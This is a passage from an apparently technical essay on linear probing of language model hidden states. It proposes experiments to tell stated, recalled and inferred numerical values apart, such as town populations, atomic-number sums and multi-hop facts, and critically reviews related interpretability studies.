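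Heinzerling and Inui ask "What is the population of Akhisar?", for which Wikidata gives 173,026. A worked set built around this question could look like this:

| Condition | Prompt | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Invented town, stated | The register gives Velmora a population of 173,026. What is the population of Velmora? | 173,026 |
| Real city, not stated | The register gives Akhisar a page of its own. What is the population of Akhisar? | 173,026, if the model recalls it |
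| Real city, false statement | The register gives Akhisar a population of 48,310. What is the population of Akhisar? | 48,310 in the prompt, 173,026 in memory |
| Invented town, not stated | The register gives Velmora a page of its own. What is the population of Velmora? | None |

The last condition sets the floor for probe performance. Researchers would score the probe's predictions against the number they assigned to Velmora in the first condition. Since they assign these numbers at random, no probe should do better than guessing the mean. If one does, information about the numbers has leaked, perhaps because the same towns are in both the training and test sets.

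The question has to repeat the name because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the second "Velmora" can receive "173,026". Probing the numeral would not help either, because Yuchi and colleagues, among others, have shown that magnitude is readable there anyway.

The recalled value for Akhisar could already be readable at the first mention. At the second mention, the model could recall the value again or copy it from the first, so researchers should probe both. The first mention also serves as a check, because the prompts with and without a false population are identical up to that point, and so are their hidden states. Any difference between them must therefore arise later.

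The two kinds of opening sentence should have the same number of tokens. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes how sensitive probes can be to format. In networks with random weights, the accuracy of already trained probes fell from 20.6–28.9% on numbered sentences to 11.1–12.2% on the same text without the numbering. Removing the numbering also shifted every later token, so format and position changed together.

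The stated and recalled values must have the same range because R² depends on their spread. Suppose a probe has a typical error of 0.2 in log10, a factor of about 1.6, in both conditions. If the stated populations are spread evenly on a log scale from 100 to 10 million, the variance of their log10 values is 25/12, or 2.08. If the real cities' populations are spread the same way but only from 100,000 to a million, the variance is 1/12, or 0.083.

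R² (stated) = 1 − 0.04 / 2.08 ≈ 0.98

R² (recalled) = 1 − 0.04 / 0.083 ≈ 0.52

The model would appear to represent stated populations much better, even though the errors are the same. The simplest solution is to give each invented town the population of a real city in the sample, and to create the false populations by shuffling the real ones among the cities. All the sets then contain the same numbers, with the same lengths and leading digits. Numbers in the test set should not appear in the training set under a different town's name.

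The real cities should be ones whose populations the model can give to within, say, 10%. The model's own answer would be a sensible target, as Heinzerling and Inui used, since populations change and the model may have learned an older figure than Wikidata's.

If the prompt contains only one number, a probe could succeed even if the model hasn't linked that number to Velmora, because attention could bring it to every later token. To check for this, researchers can state populations for several towns and ask about each in turn. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses a similar control with lists of K names, each paired with an item. Only the name in the question changes, so a probe that detects which items are in the list, or which came last, is right only 1 time in K. The probe exceeded that rate in 15 of 16 models.

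*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also uses 1/K as its main baseline. With eight pairs, this baseline is 12.5%, while guessing among all possible items would be right only 4% of the time. For populations, the equivalent is to check that the prediction changes to the right number when the question names another town. The order of the towns should also be random, because otherwise a probe could decode Zhou's addresses instead of the populations.

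In the false-population condition, researchers can correlate the probe's output with both the stated and the remembered values. Shuffling makes the two sets independent, so a probe that reads only one won't correlate with the other. Both correlations could be well above zero at the same layer if the hidden state contains both numbers.

The model's answer alone can't settle this, partly because it depends so much on wording. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with prompts that contradicted facts they had learned, such as capitals. Rephrasing the question alone could change how often a model gave the learned answer by up to 80 percentage points. A study of populations would therefore need several wordings and should record which number the model gives for each.

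Causal evidence suggests that the name matters less when the prompt supplies an answer. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) applied a restoration test like that of Meng and colleagues to 50 facts in Llama-2 7B. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token had an average effect of 0.2 without a passage but only 0.0375 with one. The paper concludes that the name does not elicit the stored fact when a passage is present. But the researchers corrupted the passage as well as the name in that condition, so the two effects aren't strictly comparable. The stored fact could also be present at the name without affecting the answer, and a probe could check for it there.

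### Moving a probe from stated to recalled values

Separate probes for stated and recalled values would show how early each kind becomes readable, but not whether the model represents both in the same way. To test that, researchers can train a probe on the stated populations of invented towns and apply it unchanged to real cities. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* calls such a probe frozen, as opposed to refit. A second probe, refit on other real cities, would show how well a probe can read recalled populations when it is trained on them.

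The frozen probe's big advantage is that it is trained on invented towns with random populations, so it can't learn to predict population from other facts about a town, such as its fame or country. If it then ranks real cities by population, it is using something that stated and recalled numbers have in common.

This could still be the general direction for size that Minegishi and colleagues propose, so researchers should also test the probe on an unrelated attribute, such as elevation. Takagi and colleagues found that irrelevant numbers can shift a probe's readings, so the prompts about real cities should contain no other numbers.

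Another useful check would be whether the direction affects the answer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies probes that read a value well but fail to change it, using birth years from 1900 to 1999 in Llama-2-7B. It links this failure to training probes without a penalty on large weights. It takes the hidden states from the last token of the name at layer 8 of 32, where interventions had the most effect. If a penalised probe trained on the stated condition could also shift the recalled population of Akhisar, that would be much stronger evidence than a high correlation.

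A poor score for the frozen probe is harder to interpret. Suppose the hidden states for recalled values have the same layout as those for stated ones but differ by a constant vector δ, which could be the kind of source signal that Brink and colleagues detect. The prediction then becomes

w · (h + δ) + b = (w · h + b) + w · δ

Every prediction is off by the same amount. If the error is 0.5 in log10 and the real cities have populations from 100,000 to a million, R² is 1 − 0.25/0.083, or about −2, even if the probe ranks the cities perfectly.

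*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows how misleading raw R² can be. In tests of a vision model on two styles of image, probes trained on one style and tested on the other had an R² of −58.8. Yet their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.38 in one direction of transfer and 0.53 in the other. Rescaling the predictions using half of the target images raised R² to 0.16 and 0.31. In untrained networks, R² was below 0.02 even after rescaling.

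To rescale the population predictions, we would replace each prediction p with a + cp, fitting a and c on half of the real cities. Two numbers are too few to encode the cities' populations, so any accurate predictions for the other half would come from the original probe.

Stated and recalled values may also be easiest to read at different layers. If recalled populations are clearest at layer 10 and stated ones at layer 16, researchers should also test a probe trained on stated values at layer 16 on recalled values at layer 10. A 32-layer model has 1,024 such pairs of training and test layers, so researchers would have to choose the best pair on one set of cities and test it on another.

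A direction can even reverse, at least for judgements of truth. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions in Gemma 3 27B. When a prompt told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples, the classifier began to rate false answers as true. A new classifier, trained on data that included such prompts, stayed fairly stable on general science questions, but it still reversed on questions about consciousness or chakras after conversations about those topics.

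Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation calls for. A sentence about a town's population is a much weaker prompt than theirs, and the answer is a number rather than a yes or no. But they found that a direction can work well for unrelated questions and fail on those the prompt bears on. If c were negative in the false-population condition, something similar might be happening.

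Combining the frozen and refit probes gives four main outcomes:

| Frozen probe on real cities | Refit probe on real cities | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works without rescaling | Works | Stated and recalled values share a direction and a scale |
| Works only after rescaling | Works | They share a direction, but the source shifts or stretches it |
| Fails | Works | They use different directions, or the refit probe reads fame or country |
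| Fails | Fails | No linear probe can find the recalled value at this token and layer |

In the third case, it could help to test the refit probe on invented towns with stated populations. If the probe has learned that capitals are large, it will fail on these towns because they have no such associations. But it would also fail if recalled populations have a direction of their own. Comparing cities of similar fame in the same country would distinguish between these two explanations.

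Transfer may well depend on which dataset the probe is trained on and which it is tested on. *How Much is Left?* (2026) tested probes that predict the length of the text a model has yet to write. When tested on other datasets, probes trained on natural-language tasks beat a simple baseline in 29 of 44 cases, while probes trained on synthetic tasks did so in only 2 of 28. Štefánik and colleagues found the same asymmetry for numerals. The invented towns are also synthetic, so a frozen probe could fail because it overfitted to the one sentence about the register. Stating the populations in many different sentences, including some from ordinary encyclopaedia text, should reduce this problem.

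## Quantities the model must work out

In some experiments, but not all, inferred quantities become readable in later layers than recalled ones. We might expect this order because a model needs both 12 and 7 before it can give their sum, whereas it can recall a birth year from a name. If the order were consistent, we could hope to tell the two kinds of quantity apart by depth. A linear probe can also do part of the arithmetic itself, which complicates the comparison.

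### Twelve, seven and nineteen

Given the prompt "The atomic number of magnesium plus the number of days in a week is", a researcher can probe for three values: 12, 7 and 19. The model could recall 12 and 7 and then add them, or it could have memorised the answer, 19. Memorisation is unlikely for such an odd question, but quite likely for "the number of hours in two days".

| Value | If the model recalls, then adds | If the model has memorised the answer |
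|---|---|---|
| 12 | Readable at "magnesium", then at the final token | Perhaps readable at "magnesium", but not needed at the final token |
| 7 | Readable at "week", then at the final token | Perhaps readable at "week", but not needed at the final token |
| 19 | Readable at the final token, in later layers than 12 and 7 | Readable at "week" or the final token, whether or not 12 and 7 are readable there |

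Finding the value 12 at "magnesium" wouldn't help decide between the two because, according to Geva and colleagues, early layers add facts about an entity whether or not the prompt needs them. The useful evidence is at the end of the prompt.

Training a probe requires many such prompts, and researchers would have to vary both parts of the sum. If every prompt used the days of the week, each sum would be 7 more than the atomic number. The best probe for the sum would then be the best probe for the atomic number with 7 added to its constant, and the two would have the same R² at every layer.

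Even with both parts varied, there is a problem. Suppose that one linear probe at the final token predicts the first number as w₁ · h + c₁ and another predicts the second as w₂ · h + c₂. Their sum is

(w₁ + w₂) · h + (c₁ + c₂)

which is also a linear probe. A regression can therefore predict 19 as soon as 12 and 7 are both readable at the same token, even if the model never adds them. A linear classifier with one class for each possible sum can do the same. If s is the sum predicted by the formula above, the classifier can give each class k the score k·s − k²/2, which is highest for the k closest to s.

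One solution is to add up the outputs of the probes for 12 and 7 and use the result as a baseline. A direct probe for 19 is evidence of addition only if it beats this baseline. Another is to probe for the last digit of the sum on a circle, as Levy and Geva did for written numbers. If the last digits of the two numbers are at angles α and β, the first coordinate for the sum is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

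This coordinate contains products, which a weighted sum of separate features for the two numbers can't produce. If the last digits are independent and evenly spread, such a weighted sum has an R² of zero. A high R² would therefore mean that the model has already combined the numbers.

### The order of events in an addition

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) traced additions through the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The model correctly answered 97.3% of problems with one to six digits. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 345 + 218 = ". Yan trained linear classifiers on the hidden state at the last prompt token and used the logit lens to find the first layer at which the correct sum was the top token.

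| Target | Where it became readable |
|---|---|
| Type of expression (a + b, b + a or a + a, with a greater than b) | Nearly 100% accuracy by layer 14 |
| Whether a digit carries | Rose from about layer 14, nearly 100% by layer 19 |
| The sum, within a range of ten such as 500 to 509 | Rose sharply around layer 16, nearly 100% from layer 19 |
| Each digit of a three-digit sum | High and stable after about layer 28 |
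| The sum as the top token in the logit lens | First between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30 |

Yan concludes that this order is consistent with computation rather than rote pattern matching, but the order is less certain than the table suggests. Within the range from 500 to 509, the first two digits never change, so a probe for the sum only has to identify the last digit. The sum probe could do this by layer 19, but the separate probe for the last digit needed nine more layers to reach a stable high accuracy.

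The amount of data may explain part of this difference. Yan used 400 examples for each sum, or 4,000 for a range of ten, but only 1,000 problems for the digit probes. If the amount of data does matter here, the depth at which the digits appear partly reflects how well Yan could train the probe, and the digits don't form a later stage.

The carry results have the same problem as the magnesium example. The ones digits produce a carry when they add up to at least 10, and a linear classifier can test this if it can read both digits. High accuracy at layer 19 could just mean that attention has brought both digits to the end of the prompt. The "type of expression" is also a comparison of sizes, because 45 + 23 and 23 + 45 differ only in which number comes first.

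Yan found that a probe for the hundreds digit, trained on additions, also works for subtraction and multiplication, but the paper is inconsistent about how well. The results section gives a peak accuracy of 60–70% for subtraction and over 80% for multiplication, while the discussion puts both near 90%, with subtraction higher. Yan acknowledges that all the evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the model uses the carries or sums that the probes find.

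Lei and Cooper found a similar gap between the probe and the logit lens for recalled atomic numbers, so the gap can't be a sign of calculation.

### Before and during written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can calculate over more than one pass through its layers. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) asked at which token each value becomes readable. They had models solve problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, A = ?" step by step, with every value a single digit. They trained a separate linear classifier for each variable at every token and layer on 10,000 problems, and tested it on another 2,000.

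These are the best accuracies at any token and layer in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Value | Operations needed | Before written reasoning | During written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 + 2 | 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| B = 2 + C | 2 | 49.0% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B | 3 | 25.1% | 100% |

The model had apparently worked out the one-step value before it began to write. The order of the equations doesn't explain this, because in a problem with two variables, the two-step value was about equally readable whether its equation came second (52.1%) or first (54.7%). The one-step value was readable beforehand in eight of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues list, and in the ninth, Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was still 86.5%.

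The probe is unlikely to have done all of this arithmetic itself, because the problems mix plus and minus signs, and a fixed weighted sum can't add the second number in some problems and subtract it in others. But the model may not need to calculate 1 + 2. There are only 100 pairs of single digits, and their sums are common in training text, so the model could recall the answer much as it recalls an atomic number.

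The scores of 25% to 50% are harder to interpret. Guessing among ten equally likely digits would give 10%, so the hidden states contain some information about the answer. That could be a partly completed calculation, or just the limits on what the answer can be. After "A = 8 +", for example, A can only be 8 or 9.

The models also calculated values they didn't need. In problems with an irrelevant third equation, the probes could read its result 99.1% of the time before the written reasoning began. A readable value therefore isn't necessarily a step towards the answer.

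To test whether the early values affect the final answer, Kudo and colleagues changed "B = 2 + 4" to "B = 2 + 3" in a separate run and copied hidden states from it into the original one. When they replaced the states in layers 12 and above at the two tokens where B was readable, the final answer changed to match the new equation in all 2,000 test problems. This never happened when they replaced the states at the next three tokens.

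However, the two tokens seem to be the last digit of the equation and the comma after it, so the copied states contain the new digit as well as the new sum. The model's written reasoning begins by repeating the equations, so a changed digit could alter the answer just by being repeated there. When Kudo and colleagues forced the model to write the original reasoning after the swap, the answer always matched the written text.

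Requiring a model to answer without writing out any steps is a better test of hidden calculation. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct this way on addition and subtraction problems of up to five steps, and trained classifiers at each layer to predict the result of every step. The model got more than half of the five-step problems right, but according to Kudo and colleagues' summary, intermediate results were hard to detect in models without special training. The model may have used another method or represented the results in a form that the classifiers missed.

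Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, come closest to the magnesium design, because their models had to recall several numbers and then use them. They trained 12-layer transformers on 1,000 invented entities with numerical attributes such as height, and asked them which of three or more had the highest or lowest value. The models had learned the attributes of the test entities but had never seen those entities in a comparison during training.

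One model gave only the answer, and another wrote out the recalled values first. With three entities, the first answered 91% of the test questions correctly and the second 96%. In the first model, a linear probe could not read the answer in early layers, and the probe's accuracy rose gradually to a peak near the output. In the second, the probe's accuracy was high at every depth. The answer to the same comparison can therefore be readable from the early layers or only from later ones, depending on whether the recalled values are already in the text.

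### An average after one block

Some quantities that the prompt never states take only a few layers to work out. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533, 460, 689, 432". After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, so it had inferred the mean and spread from the samples.

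They trained a linear classifier at each of the model's 16 layers to choose among nine possible means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. Accuracy was 87% at layer 0 and rose to 99% at layer 15. The probed tokens were commas, which all have the same embedding, so "layer 0" must mean the output of the first block, after attention has run once.

To reach this score, the hidden state after a single block must already combine information from at least about 34 numbers, not just the last few. The nine means are 50 apart, so an estimate usually has to fall within 25 of the true mean for that mean to be the closest. The average of n samples has a standard error of 100/√n, so choosing the mean closest to that average would be right about 29% of the time with one sample, 87% with 34 and 99% with about 100.

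Attention is well suited to computing a mean, because it takes weighted averages. If a head gives equal weight to all the earlier numbers, and some direction in the vectors it collects tracks each number's size, then its output along that direction tracks the mean of the numbers. The spread would be harder to compute, because it depends on squared distances from the mean.

A quantity the model must infer can still be readable almost immediately. The score after the first block is just below the 90% rule's threshold of 0.891 (0.9 × 0.99). Many recalled facts become readable much later.

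Sarfati and colleagues also found that the hidden states for different means lie along a curve. A classifier that separates 300 from 350 works less well the further a pair of means is from those values. When they moved last-layer states in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the model's predictions at the halfway point had too large a spread. Following the curve kept the spread close to 100. A single linear regression over the whole range could therefore understate how readable a well-represented mean is.

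### Two facts in a row

Two-hop questions combine two recalled facts. To name the capital of the country where a person was born, a model that works step by step must first find the country, called the bridge entity, and then its capital. If it answers without first writing out the country, both steps must happen inside its layers.

Studies of two-hop questions generally find that the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the logit lens to prompts with a subject followed by two relations. It tracked the bridge at the first relation and the answer at the second, and identified layer 5 as the transition, after which the answer's probability began to rise.

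*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports evidence for the same order when the model has to infer the relations from examples. Gemma-2-27B received pairs such as "Lausanne, Bern" and had to complete the pair starting with "Oshawa" by answering "Ottawa". The prompt never mentions Canada, but the model appears to represent the country before it finds the capital.

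The order is less consistent for longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions with two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly, and for which the models also recalled every separate fact. It used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and checks which entities the model then outputs. The table gives the average earliest layer at which each entity appeared.

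| Model | Entity and token | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | First bridge, last subject token | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Answer, last token of the question | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | First bridge, last subject token | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-J | Answer, last token of the question | 8.4 | 5.1 | 9.5 |

In Llama 3, the answer to a four-hop question appeared, on average, in an earlier layer than the first bridge, which shouldn't happen if the model resolves one hop after another. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They suggest that the model recalls several related facts at once in early layers, and that attention later selects the answer. In GPT-J, the answer didn't, on average, appear earlier than the first bridge for any number of hops tested, although only 42 of its four-hop questions qualified.

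Unlike a linear probe, Patchscopes has the model keep processing a hidden state after the researchers insert it, and the model can then recall further facts. An entity in the output may therefore not have been present in the original state, which matters most in early layers. Liu and colleagues recognise that early readings are noisy, but they report that the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remains after filtering.

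An early answer could also be a guess. A question that asks for a continent has only a few possible answers, so the model may favour one before it has worked through the chain. Liu and colleagues compare this early signal to intuition. They found that disrupting early activations at the last tokens affected Llama 3's answer much less than disrupting the subject did. The last tokens mattered more in GPT-J. So Llama 3 seems to rely less on the signal than GPT-J does, although the inversion is clearest in Llama 3.

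A model that knows each fact can't always combine them. Llama 3 correctly answered 59% of the two-hop questions for which it knew both facts, and 41% of the four-hop questions for which it knew all four. Numbers may be especially difficult as intermediate answers. Kudo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models combined facts well when the intermediate answer was a country and poorly when it was a year.

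One reason is that a hidden state can contain the bridge in a form that the next step can't use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) used the hidden state from the first hop as the input to the second. The model completely failed to find the answer for combinations unlike those in training. Adding simple training examples in which an entity maps to itself restored two-hop reasoning, because the model had needed to learn that Canada as an output and Canada as an input are the same thing.

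Depth follows the order of the steps most closely in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tested chains of up to 25 hops and probed for the entities along the way. Entities further along the chain became readable in later loops, forming a staircase when readability is plotted by loop and hop. The stages overlap because information about the current entity persists while information about the next one builds up.

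### A direction for reasoning

Instead of comparing depths, researchers could look for a signal that the model is reasoning rather than recalling. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claim to have found one. At each layer, they took the hidden state at the last token of each question and calculated

r = average over reasoning questions − average over memory questions

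Hong and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The reasoning questions included school mathematics problems, and the memory questions included factual questions about entities. For MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many subjects, GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it required.

The two kinds of question separated along r in all the models, most clearly in the middle layers. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, a question's position along r had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary. Hong and colleagues also report that shifting hidden states along r improved performance on reasoning tasks.

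But mathematics problems and factual questions also use different words. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how much this could explain, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length and the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The table gives the accuracy of several classifiers:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | 64.8% |
| Word frequencies | 96.0% |
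| One direction in the hidden state | 99.75% |
| All 1,024 entries of the hidden state | 99.75% |
| Hidden state, with random labels | 48.8% |

Classifying 400 prompts by their hidden states produced one error, and classifying them by word frequencies produced 16. Most of the separation therefore doesn't require information about how the model will answer. The direction also separated the prompts almost perfectly from the first layer on, before the model could have done much recall or reasoning. Nabi suggests that early layers pick up differences in vocabulary and format.

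Matching for length was essential. In an earlier comparison without it, length alone classified about 96.5% of prompts correctly.

Nabi also compared the model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The two kinds of prompt were still almost perfectly separable, but the direction separating them had changed a lot. The old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45. A direction found in one version of a model may therefore detect reasoning poorly in the next.

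These results don't refute Hong and colleagues. Nabi tested one much smaller model and made no interventions, and a difference in wording can't by itself explain why a shift along r would improve reasoning. Still, the direction could represent "this looks like a mathematics problem", which might well help a model to solve one. To test whether it represents reasoning itself, researchers would need almost identically worded questions, some of which the model answers from memory and others by working the answer out.

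### From late to inferred

The argument from depth is that a model can't compute a result before it has the inputs, and each further step takes more layers. Inferred values should therefore emerge later than recalled ones, so a value that emerges late was probably inferred.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) argues that if a model merely retrieved a sum, certain layers should map directly to the answer. In the experiments, predictions instead approached the correct sum gradually. Some layers favoured numbers with the right remainder after division by 2 or 10, which is good evidence of arithmetic. The gradual approach on its own is weaker evidence, because recalled dates also become readable gradually over many layers in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments.

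The last step of the argument from depth is also weak. Even if most inferred values emerge late, a late value may still be recalled. Suppose a model infers 10 of 100 answers and recalls the other 90. If 8 of the inferred answers and 27 of the recalled ones emerge late, only 8 of the 35 late answers, or 23%, are inferred. Depth is useful evidence only if recalled values rarely emerge late, but they could do so for several reasons.

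One possible cause is that some facts are rare in the training data. Merullo and colleagues found that linear maps from subject to answer work less well for such facts. They didn't measure the depth at which these facts emerge, but a model could plausibly need more layers to produce a readable value when the link between a name and a number is weak.

Some delays and failures involve no inference. Answers of several tokens can also cause a delay, because their first token tends to appear in later layers than the rest. The form of the question matters too. Lei and Cooper's probes read atomic numbers less well in the late layers at a question mark than at the end of an unfinished sentence. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, a model that recalled a capital after "is" could fail to retrieve it after a colon.

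A value that is readable in an early layer was not necessarily recalled. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, the mean was readable after one block, and a linear probe can compute a sum itself as soon as the parts are available.

A fairer test would compare prompts with the same answer. Potassium has atomic number 19, so "The atomic number of potassium is" and the magnesium prompt both lead to the token "19" after "is". If 19 emerged later in the magnesium prompt, the cause could be addition, but it could also be that the prompt is longer and less familiar. Researchers could add a third prompt, "The atomic number of kalium is", which uses the Latin name for potassium and needs no addition. If 19 emerged just as late there, the delay in the magnesium prompt would not be evidence of addition.
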